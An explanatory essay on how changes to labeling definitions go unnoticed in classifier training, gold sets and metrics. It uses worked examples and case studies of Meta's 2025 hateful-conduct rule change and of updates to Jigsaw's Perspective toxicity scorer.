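A model can follow a definition in general and still leave particular judgments unchanged. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine language models only the name of a category, such as "toxic", and had them label online comments. Adding further instructions or examples then corrected only 34.8% of the original errors, and 20.8% of those that a model had made with more than 90% confidence.

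In the same study, giving the models a definition from a different dataset clearly changed their labels. The share of comments they labeled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, and 9 to 13 points too high with broad ones. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91%, so it did not indicate when a definition was the wrong one.

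The low correction rate may understate how closely the models follow a written definition. Errors here are disagreements with the dataset's human labels, and Casanova and colleagues raise the possibility that the annotators did not follow the definition closely. On average, the models did slightly better with a hate-speech definition from a dataset of Fox News comments (82.6% accuracy) than with each dataset's own definition (82.0%).

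The effect of a definition also seems to depend on the kind of task. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested models with expert-written, altered and swapped definitions. The models often relied on what they had learned in training, particularly in general tasks, while explicit definitions helped more in specialized tasks. Revising the definition of an everyday term such as "toxic" may therefore change a model's labels less than revising the definition of a technical term.

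The strongest evidence for the worry that a new definition may change the guidelines but not the labels comes from *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The paper audits language models that label news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The researchers shuffled each codebook so that every definition stood under a different category's name. If the definition of a rally now stands under "march", for example, a model that follows the codebook should label a rally "march".

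The models rarely followed the shuffled definitions. Mistral-7B, the main model in the audit, followed the shuffled definition for 10.8% of the protest reports and kept the original label for 55.8%. Picking one of the eight labels at random would have matched the shuffled definition 12.5% of the time. For the manifestos, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the shuffled definitions more often on protests and violence, at 24.5% for each, but it too kept the original label about twice as often.

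These results seem to contradict the protest experiment by Mamaev and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. Most revisions change the boundary of a category but keep its core, as the Crowd Counting Consortium's did, and in that experiment the models mostly followed the new text. Mishra and colleagues kept every boundary and swapped the category names, which even a careful human annotator might take for a misprint. They also tested older models. Their audit is most relevant to an organization that gives an existing category name a largely new meaning, since the name itself seems to keep the model closer to the old one. In a variant where only two protest categories traded definitions, replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's F1 score against the new labels from 0.22 to 0.48, but the same change made almost no difference for Mistral on the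 other two datasets.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each dataset's original human labels, which improved their ordinary scores in all six cases. On the shuffled codebooks, it also raised the rate at which they kept the original label in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the definition rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. A team that fine-tunes on old labels and then edits the definition in the prompt may find that fine-tuning improved the model's scores but made it harder to redirect.

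Labeled examples in the prompt had much more influence than definitions. The researchers searched the training data for the texts most similar to the one being classified and showed them to the model with their labels. When they moved every definition to a new name but kept the examples' old labels, Mistral's average F1 score against the new labels was between 0.02 and 0.03 on the three datasets. When they relabeled the same examples to match the moved definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. If a team rewrites the definition in its prompt but leaves the stored examples unchanged, many of the model's answers will probably follow the examples.

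## How an old definition survives in training data and test scores

Like examples in a prompt, the stored labels used for training and testing can become outdated, and the effects are wider. If nobody updates these labels when the definition changes, a classifier can apply the old definition and still get an excellent score.

1. A test score measures how often a model's decisions match the labels in the gold set.
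2. Those labels follow the guideline that was in force when annotators made them.
3. The guideline's definition has changed and the gold set has not.

It follows that the score measures agreement with the old definition.

The first premise is true because of how people calculate scores. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) reserves the word "risk" for a model's error rate against labels known to be correct, and calls the error rate against possibly faulty labels a "disagreement rate". After the labeling guidelines are revised, an old gold set can provide only a disagreement rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) likewise separates "original accuracy" from "corrected accuracy", and notes that practitioners normally measure original accuracy.

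The second premise needs a qualification because annotators don't always follow the written guidelines. Where annotators departed from the guidelines, the gold set reflects how they labeled in practice. That practice still predates the revision, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the team. Some teams refresh their test sets, but often for another reason. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) warns that a neglected test set drifts away from live traffic and gives misleading results. Among other remedies, it suggests resampling the test items to match the traffic. Resampling corrects the mix of items but leaves outdated labels unchanged.

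A definition change makes the old labels wrong for a particular set of items, so a model that repeats those errors gains an advantage when it is scored against them. Random labeling mistakes lower every model's score without creating this advantage. Suppose annotators flip each label at random with probability *e*, which is below one half. A model with a true error rate of *r* then has an expected disagreement rate of *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*. This rises with *r*, so the better model still gets the better expected score, as Diochnos explains.

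### A worked example

Suppose a gold set has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 violate the old rule. A new rule allows 300 of these and prohibits 100 others, so 800 posts now violate it. The affected set has 400 posts, or 4% of the total. The deployed model is perfect under the old rule, so it flags exactly the original 1,000.

| | Violates the new rule | Does not violate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
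| Flagged by the old model | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |

On the old gold set, the model scores 100% on every measure. Under the new rule, its accuracy is (700 + 8,900) / 10,000, or 96%. Its precision is 700 / 1,000, or 70%, and its recall is 700 / 800, or 87.5%.

Suppose an engineer builds a replacement that is perfect under the new rule. On the old gold set, it gets 96% accuracy, 87.5% precision and 70% recall. A team that picks the higher-scoring model will keep the old one.

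Real models make mistakes under the old rule, which affects how much accuracy they lose when the rule changes. For a classifier that answers yes or no, the revision reverses whether each decision in the affected set counts as right. If the affected set is a share *d* of all items and the model was right on a share *a* of it, accuracy changes by *d*(1 − 2*a*). A perfect model loses all of *d*, or 4 points here, while a model that was right on only 60% of the affected items loses 0.8 points. Revisions often concern borderline items, on which models tend to do worse, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the revision was small.

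### Measured losses

Lamaakal measured the loss of accuracy on records of payments, census respondents, network traffic and research papers, using labeling rules that a program could apply. Without an update, a model was 82.7% accurate under the revised rules, compared with 92.8% for a model retrained after complete relabeling. The revisions affected 10.8% of the stored records on average. If the old model had also started at 92.8% and was no worse on the affected records than on others, the formula above predicts a fall to 83.6%, close to the measured 82.7%.

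Results are harder to interpret when people apply the rules. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had moderators sort 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. They then simulated a policy revision that exempted, for example, posts about the pain of missing someone. The revision changed 10,000 labels. The precision of a model fine-tuned for the task, averaged over the four levels, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

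An outdated model can't fully explain this drop. The exemptions only lower a post's risk level, so every post that was labeled safe stays safe. If the model's decisions had stayed the same, its precision on the safe class could not have fallen, yet it fell from 78.1% to 66.7%. Either the model's decisions changed, perhaps because it received different policy text, or the revision also raised some posts' risk levels. The new rule may also be harder to apply, since a model that had no examples and relied on the written policy lost about 4 points.

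Since 2012, researchers have used a gold set from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images using revised class definitions and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Supervised image classifiers gained at most 1.2 points of accuracy on the new labels, while general models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6. Part of these gains comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any of several labels when an image shows several objects.

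A better comparison uses the 2,763 images whose single new label differs from the original. GPT-5.4 was right on 46.1% of them, and the supervised model EVA-02 on 35.6%. On single-label images where the old and new labels agree, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. A likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned patterns specific to the original labeling as well as the classes themselves. But the annotators could see suggestions from multimodal models while checking their work, which may have biased some labels in favor of such models. The project also corrected plain mistakes while revising definitions, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the definitions.

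The choice of labels sometimes determines which model scores higher. On the original labels, the supervised model EffNetV2 beat the vision-language model SigLIP2 by 87.1% to 85.8%, but on the new ones SigLIP2 led slightly, 88.4% to 88.2%. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected fresh labels for the same images in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and found that recent models had improved much less than the original labels suggested. But reversals may not be common. *Pervasive Label Errors* compared 34 models on ImageNet and found that correcting the test set left the main conclusions largely unchanged.

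### Retraining on a mixed archive

Retraining may seem to solve the problem, since annotators now use the new rule and their labels enter the archive every month. But unless someone corrects the old labels, the archive contains both definitions. Consider one kind of post in the affected set, and let *w* be the share of its labels that annotators made under the new rule. Under log loss, the best output for a model is the share of yes labels, which is now

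(1 − *w*) Q_old(*x*) + *w* Q_new(*x*).

If a share *w* of the training labels follows the new rule, the classifier's predicted probability of a positive label is *w* for posts the rule newly covers and 1 − *w* for posts it no longer covers. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier keeps the old decision on both groups until new labels are the majority.

If the archive holds 36 months of old labels and the labeling rate is constant, the new labels' share of the total after *m* months is *w* = *m* / (36 + *m*). That share is 25% after a year and reaches one half after 36 months. A model retrained after a year would still classify all 400 affected posts by the old definition.

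*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies labels that are flipped with a probability that depends on the item. It proves that if this probability is below one half for every item, the best decisions at a threshold of 0.5 are the same as they would be without the flips. This helps when the flipped labels are mistakes. But in an archive that mixes old and new labels, the correct new labels are the minority, so the best decisions still follow the old definition.

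Menon and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't extend to other thresholds, which many organizations use because one kind of error is worse than the other. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach for blocking payments. If missing a violation is four times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the best threshold is 0.2. With that threshold and 36 months of old labels, the waiting times are very uneven.

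| Threshold | Months until the model flags added posts | Months until it stops flagging released posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 144 | 9 |

Between months 9 and 144, a model can apply either of two policies that no guideline ever contained, depending on its threshold. In the worked example, a model with a threshold of 0.2 flags all 1,100 posts that violate either rule, and one with a threshold of 0.8 flags only the 700 that violate both.

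These figures assume that annotators agree with one another. Suppose instead that 10% would flag a post under the old rule and 70% would under the new one. The average label then passes 0.5 only when two thirds of the labels are new, which takes 72 months. If the share rises from 40% to 90%, it takes 9 months.

How soon the model learns the new definition depends on the share of new labels among the affected posts, which can differ from the share in the whole archive. With active learning of the kind that Markov and colleagues used, annotators would see many newly exempted posts, which a confident old model scores highly, and few newly included posts, which it scores near zero. The model could therefore learn the exemptions fairly soon but take much longer than 36 months to learn the additions.

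There are several ways to shorten the wait:

- **Giving recent labels more weight.** If each new label counts six times as much as an old one, 6 months are enough at a threshold of 0.5. If a label's weight halves every year, it takes about 11 months.
- **Deleting old labels.** A team that trains only on the latest 12 months has a majority of new labels after 6. But most of the deleted labels are still correct (96% in the worked example). In Lamaakal's experiments, updating the model on only the most recent 20% of records gave 88.5% accuracy, about 4 points below complete relabeling.
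- **Letting the model see the date.** If the inputs include the date, a flexible model can learn one rule for each period and apply the latest one to new posts. Other inputs can give the date away. Posts about a new video game have only new labels, so a model may follow the new rule on them while it follows the old rule on older subjects.

Many teams hold back a random part of the archive as a test set, so it contains the same mixture of old and new labels. When a quarter of the labels in the affected set are new, the old decisions match the other three quarters. In the worked example, the old model would score 99%, while a model that is perfect under the new rule would score 97%. The two would score the same only at month 36, which is also when retraining starts to produce the new decisions.

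### When only one part changes

The table below uses the same 10,000 posts. In each row, everything starts out following the old rule, and the organization then updates only one part. The reporting definition is the rule reviewers apply to a random sample of posts when the organization publishes the prevalence of violations.

| Updated part | Accuracy on the gold set | Posts flagged | Published prevalence | What an observer might conclude |
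|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | falls from 100% to 96% | fall from 1,000 to 800 | 10% | the new model is worse |
| Training labels | 100% until the next retraining, then 96% | 1,000 until then, afterwards 800 | 10% | something went wrong in retraining |
| Gold set | falls from 100% to 96% | 1,000 | 10% | the model has decayed |
| Reporting definition | 100% | 1,000 | falls from 10% to 8% | users are behaving better |

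All four conclusions are wrong, and the first two could lead a team to undo a correct update. The third at least prompts someone to look at the model. Updating only the reporting definition may be the most misleading case, because the organization publishes figures under the new rule while enforcing the old one, and every test of the model still looks perfect.

When a team replaces its gold labels bit by bit, the old model's accuracy falls from 100% to 96% over months. This looks like gradual concept drift, even though the labeling rule changed in a single day.

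### How each measure reacts

If only 55 of 10,000 posts are violations, as in the earlier harassment example, and a revision stops counting 20 of them as violations, a model that was perfect under the old rule is still 99.8% accurate, but its precision drops to 64%. Precision and recall also show the direction of the revision. For such a model, removing posts from the violation category lowers only precision, and adding posts lowers only recall.

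AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking without a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. If the old model in the worked example outputs only 0 and 1, its AUROC under the new rule is 0.92. If it gives finer scores, AUROC depends on where the affected posts rank within the flagged and unflagged groups. It is 0.996 when the released posts score lowest among the flagged posts and the added posts score highest among the rest, and 0.85 when both orders are reversed. Accuracy is 96% in all three cases.

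AUROC may therefore not reveal a revision that only moves a limit. If a bank lowers its limit for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000 and the model's score rises steadily with the amount, AUROC is 1 under both rules. But the model still misses every payment between the two limits unless someone lowers its threshold. Menon and colleagues prove that certain label flips that become more common toward the borderline also leave the ranking unchanged. An exemption for a whole type of post, such as insults between friends, doesn't fit that pattern because it also reverses the labels of clear cases. AUROC can even rise after a change, as it did for a sepsis model that ranked patients better under a definition it was not trained on.

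A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 should be violations. The old model gives 1,000 posts a score of 1, but only 70% of them violate the new rule, and 1.1% of the posts with a score of 0 also violate it. Checking calibration against the old gold set would reveal neither error. Tax and colleagues point out that the usual calibration methods need a separate set of labeled data. If those labels follow the old definition, recalibration fits the scores to that definition, and any estimate of expected loss based on the scores will also be wrong. Recalibrating on new labels would change the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.011. These probabilities would be right on average, but the model still couldn't distinguish the 300 posts that the new rule allows from the other 700, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag the same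 posts as before.

Whether the revision changes the prevalence estimate depends on how the organization calculates it. Counting the model's flags gives 10% before and after the revision, since the model hasn't changed. Reviewers who apply the new rule to a random sample find 8%, even though users are posting the same things as before. Some teams correct the number of flags for the model's errors by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. With new labels this gives 1,000 × 0.7 / 0.875 = 800, which is the correct count under the new rule. With the old gold set, precision and recall are both 100%, so the correction leaves the count at 1,000.

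### Would complaints reveal the mismatch?

An organization doesn't depend on test scores alone, because some users will complain if the classifier enforces the wrong rule. The people who wrote the 300 released posts have good grounds for an appeal, and their appeals could reveal the problem within days.

The number of appeals may not change when the guideline does. Suppose 5% of people whose posts the model flags file an appeal. The frozen model flags the same 1,000 posts as before the revision, so there are still 50 appeals, unless users read the new policy and become more willing to object. The success rate should rise from zero to 30%, because about 15 of the 50 appeals should succeed under the new rule. That rise would be hard to overlook, but it will appear only if someone compares the reviewers' decisions with the model's and the reviewers have the new guideline, since under the old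 one they would reject all 15.

Appeals also don't reveal mistakes on the 100 posts that the new rule adds, because the users who wrote them have no reason to object when the model takes no action. Other users may report such posts, but those whose reports of similar posts were rejected under the old rule may have stopped reporting them.

Labels for payment fraud arrive late, and investigators also miss some cases, according to Tax and colleagues at the travel company Booking.com. When the system blocks a payment automatically, the company can only suspect fraud, because nobody finds out whether the payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. A wrongly blocked customer might complain, or might just book somewhere else.

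Some companies avoid this problem by approving a fixed share of transactions as a control group, regardless of the model's score, and tracking the outcomes. This gives them an unbiased sample but lets some fraud through. The sample can reveal a definition change only if the people who label it use the new definition.

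## Content moderation: changed rules and unchanged category names

In the worked example, an organization seemed to have better-behaved users after changing only its reporting definition. Real platform statistics can mislead readers in the same way. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it has kept publishing figures for "prevalence" and "mistakes". A different problem arose when Jigsaw updated its toxicity scorer, Perspective, and researchers kept comparing new results with scores from older versions.

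### What Meta now permits

Meta announced changes to its content moderation rules on January 7, 2025, and renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct". Users may now call gay people "mentally ill" and immigrants "trash", according to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*. A member of Meta's public policy team described the changes internally as an effort to "undo mission creep". The overhaul also cut fact-checking and eased limits on discussing immigration and gender identity, according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

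Outsiders cannot easily tell how many posts the new rules affect. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, an announcement from April 2025, covers 11 cases, several of them about migrants or transgender people. The board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, found that the new rules did not change the outcome of any of them. But it had picked these cases because they raised difficult questions about free expression, so they are a poor guide to ordinary posts.

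### What prevalence and mistakes count

Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate prevalence, which is how often people see content that breaks its rules. For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the prevalence of "violations", which do not include posts that the policy permits.

Let *K* be the share of views on posts that both the old and new rules prohibit, and *R* the share on posts that only the old rule prohibits. Published prevalence is *K* + *R* before the change and *K* after it. The figures below are invented.

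| Per million views | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that both rules prohibit (*K*) | 120 | 200 |
| Posts that only the old rule prohibits (*R*) | 80 | 300 |
| Published prevalence | 0.020% | 0.020% |
| Prevalence under the old rule | 0.020% | 0.050% |

Published prevalence stays level here, although people see two and a half times as much of what the old rule prohibited. They also see more of what the new rule still prohibits, because if prevalence is the same after a rule has narrowed, *K* must have grown by as much as *R* used to contribute. The exception is when *R* was too small to affect the published figure, which is possible because Meta publishes prevalence in ranges such as 0.06–0.07%.

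These reports define a mistake as the removal of content that did not violate the rules. A newly permitted post that stays online counts as neither a removal nor a mistake. But if an old classifier still removes the post, that removal is now a mistake, although it would have been correct under the old rule. Relaxing a rule without updating the systems that enforce it should therefore increase mistakes.

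### The reports before and after the change

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) covers the last quarter under the old rules and includes no data on the January changes. However, Meta said it had so far seen no "meaningful impact" on prevalence and that mistakes had measurably decreased.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), published in May, gave the first figures under the new rules. Meta wrote that prevalence had remained "largely consistent" for most types of violation, with two exceptions on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta did not list hateful conduct as an exception, so its prevalence presumably stayed about level even though the definition had narrowed.

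Removals fell sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct on Facebook in the first quarter, its lowest figure since 2018. But EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives 3.4 million as the total for Facebook and Instagram.

Meta also reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. In December 2024 it removed millions of pieces of content every day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. A platform can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts, without becoming more accurate. If it removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and later removes 50, 7 or 8 of them wrongly, its precision is about 85% both times. According to EMARKETER, Meta's total removals fell by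 as much as 50%, so this may explain some of the improvement. SMEX, a digital-rights organization based in Beirut, argues that the drop in mistakes is a byproduct of Meta looking for fewer violations.

### Thresholds, switched-off systems and retraining

Meta changed its enforcement at the same time as its rules. It continued to search proactively for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them. It also gave some classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post.

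Each of these changes would have affected the published figures differently if Meta had made it alone. The table shows these effects, assuming that users keep posting the same things and that the people counting apply the rule in force.

| Change | Removals | Prevalence | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed rule, same systems | same | falls | rise |
| Higher thresholds, same rule | fall | rises | fall |
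| Systems switched off, same rule | fall | rises | fall |

Meta reported fewer removals, fewer mistakes and roughly level prevalence. The cuts in enforcement can explain the first two. Level prevalence could mean that the relaxed rule offset those cuts, or that both effects were small, and the totals are not enough to tell which. Spam removals on Facebook also fell by half, from 730 million to 366 million according to Engadget, and a new rule about insults can't have caused that. This is some evidence that the cuts in enforcement caused much of the drop in removals.

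Raising a threshold is also a poor substitute for retraining a classifier on a new definition. Suppose a classifier trained on the old labels gives 0.97 to a post that calls immigrants trash, which the new rule permits, and 0.85 to a veiled insult that is still prohibited. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would leave the insult up and still remove the permitted post. Switching the system off avoids this because it then enforces no definition. Relying on user reports may bring decisions closer to the new rule if the reviewers who handle them use the new guideline.

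In its summaries of the integrity reports from February 2025 to March 2026, Meta does not disclose whether it retrained any classifier on labels made under the new rules, corrected its old labels, or updated its test sets. "Improving" a switched-off system could include all of these steps or none of them. In May 2025, Meta wrote that it had begun testing large language models trained on its Community Standards, but it did not specify which version.

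The total number of mistakes could have fallen by half even if classifiers had kept enforcing the old rule on hateful posts, so the total can't show whether they changed. Meta's 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct that quarter average about 38,000 a day. By comparison, the error rate Meta gave for December 2024 implies at least 200,000 mistakes a day across all removals, even if it removed only two million items a day.

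Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) offers a small sign that past decisions remained in force after the rules behind them changed. In the report, published eleven months after the policy change, Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to ensure that it was not acting on "policies that no longer exist". Meta doesn't connect this review to the January changes in particular.

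### New training for reviewers, new figures

Later reports contain direct evidence that labeling practice affects measured prevalence. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed an apparent rise in the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram to improved measurement and said that views of such content had not increased. Several prevalence figures rose in the third quarter, and Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and revised review workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same explanation for a rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025.

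Violent and graphic content on Facebook shows how many causes can lie behind a single series of numbers.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | increased | changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely reviewer training and review workflows |
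| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

The figure tripled in a year and a half, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much more violence users saw. It is also unclear whether the training changed the definition or only corrected misreadings of it. Meta warned readers about the effect on its nudity and violence figures. Its summary for the first quarter of 2025 has no such warning about hateful conduct, even though that rule itself had changed.

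The third-quarter report also introduced a better measure of mistakes, "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are around 91% and 92%. Unlike a count of mistakes, precision doesn't automatically improve when a company removes less. But it depends on the rule the checkers apply, and it leaves out every violation Meta missed.

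More breaks in the series are likely. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. It also announced a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and moved its enforcement against violence-inducing conspiracy networks into the Violence and Incitement policy. It would now remove QAnon and Antifa content that also contains signals of a threat. The correct label for a post can therefore change, and a removal can move from one heading of the report to another, even if what users write stays the same.

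### Requests for comparable figures

SMEX argues that Meta's figures for early 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones, and that Meta should disclose how its policy changes affect the figures. It also quotes the Oversight Board as asking for transparency reporting that is "comparable over time", but that phrase is not in the board's April 2025 announcement. There, the board criticized Meta for making the changes "hastily" and made 17 recommendations. One was that Meta should assess how the new rules affect human rights, update the board every six months and report publicly. According to *Posts displaying South Africa apartheid era flag*, a page on one of the cases, the board will consider this recommendation met when Meta supplies "robust data and analysis" on how well its measures against harm are working.

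That request may not produce comparable prevalence figures. Meta would have to label the same sample of posts under the old and new rules and publish both results, at least for the quarter in which it switched. The board also asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection has uneven effects around the world. The early figures on mistakes are of little use for that assessment because they cover only the United States, and 95% of the people who use Meta's services live elsewhere.

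### Holding the definition fixed

Outsiders can avoid the problem by applying one definition to posts from both periods. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did this for nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the US House of Representatives. It used language models to find comments from the six months before and after the change that probably violated Meta's current policies. The results below are from WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

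| Comments that probably violate Meta's current rules | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

The relaxed definition can't explain these increases, because CCDH applied the same rules throughout. If anything, it probably understates them, since both columns omit comments that only the old rule prohibited. However, the table contains counts, so some of the increase could come from a larger number of comments. The second period also includes the start of a new presidency, so the study can't separate the effect of Meta's weaker enforcement from that of politics.

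Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that CCDH's manual check found the classifier about 79% accurate. That can't be the accuracy over all 8 million comments, because a 21% error rate would mean about 1.7 million errors, and the models flagged only about 100,000 comments. The check must have used a sample with a much higher share of violations. Still, an error rate that stayed the same in both periods would not by itself produce a fourfold increase.

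Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", which also appears in AFP's *Watchdog* (2026). Both sides could be right, because prevalence is based on content views across a whole platform, whereas CCDH counted comments on politicians' pages. Also, if Meta compared the quarters of 2025 with one another, nearly all of its data came from after the change.

For an earlier study, ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between January 1 and April 7, 2025. JNS's *Spike in Jew hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reports Meta's objection that the old rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples in ADL's report. If so, the rule change did not affect whether these comments were allowed, and a rise in their number would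 need some other explanation, such as users feeling freer to write them. ADL rated the comments with its own antisemitism classifier and with Perspective. Researchers have often used Perspective for this kind of measurement, but it has changed over the years.

### A scorer that changed after researchers had published its scores

Jigsaw's Perspective model scores short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. It retrained the model from time to time and warned users that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these updates had affected published research.

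Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. It has about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. A language model writes its own continuation of each prompt, and Perspective scores that continuation. The dataset also includes Perspective's 2020 scores for the original texts. When the researchers rescored those texts in February 2023, the number of prompts above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This is a 46% drop, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

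Many of the largest score changes look like corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the largest increases were for phrases containing unusual compound swear words, which the old version had missed. Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity covers neither of the sentences whose scores fell and probably covers most of the phrases whose scores rose, so these examples don't suggest that the definition changed. But Jigsaw did not document its annotation process, so outsiders can't rule out that it also changed the annotators' instructions.

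Here the model changed while the scores in papers and datasets stayed the same, which is the reverse of the problem with a frozen model. In both cases, people compare scores produced under different standards, and the shared name "toxicity" makes the mismatch hard to notice.

The mismatch affected rankings in the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a Stanford benchmark that had tested 37 language models with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, which changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the ranks of 24. The score of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 0.107 to 0.090, moving it from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept its score of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models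 moved past it.

These shifts look larger as ranks than as scores because many models in the lower half were only thousandths apart. The top of the table barely changed, and most of the top places belonged to models from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked. Still, HELM was only about six months old, so even a short gap between scoring dates was enough to make a comparison unfair.

New methods could also gain an undeserved advantage. When UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, came out in late 2022, its developers compared it with older techniques whose scores they had copied from a 2021 paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs, UDDIA compared less favorably with most of the other techniques than it had on publication. A more lenient scorer had probably contributed to its apparent lead. UDDIA's own expected maximum toxicity, the average of the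 worst score among 25 continuations of each prompt, also fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months.

Rescoring only some of the texts creates a further error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the 2020 scores for the prompts while getting new scores for the continuations. Models then looked less toxic than when both parts had new scores, especially after toxic prompts. This is likely because the old "toxic" group contained thousands of harmless prompts, such as the one about arthropods, and harmless prompts tend to get harmless continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a control set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control scores change.

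### One company's definition

Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the loss shows how much a research field had come to depend on a tool it did not control. Of the 241 papers they surveyed that use or study Perspective, researchers tested it against other classifiers in 83 and used it as an instrument in 140: to study online discussions (50), filter training data for language models (29), and evaluate language models or their inputs (61).

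Hartmann and colleagues argue chiefly that the field's working definition of toxicity "collapsed into a single system's decision threshold". Researchers used Perspective to filter training text, to produce the scores on which they trained new classifiers, and to grade the resulting models. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would therefore score well, just as an outdated classifier does on an outdated gold set. For example, Perspective gives too much African-American English a high toxicity score. Filtering with Perspective removes such text from the training data, and a test that relies on Perspective can't reveal the loss.

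The definition behind these scores also differed slightly from the one Jigsaw published. The published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for annotators required only one of the two. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away is toxic under those instructions but not under the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity drives people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

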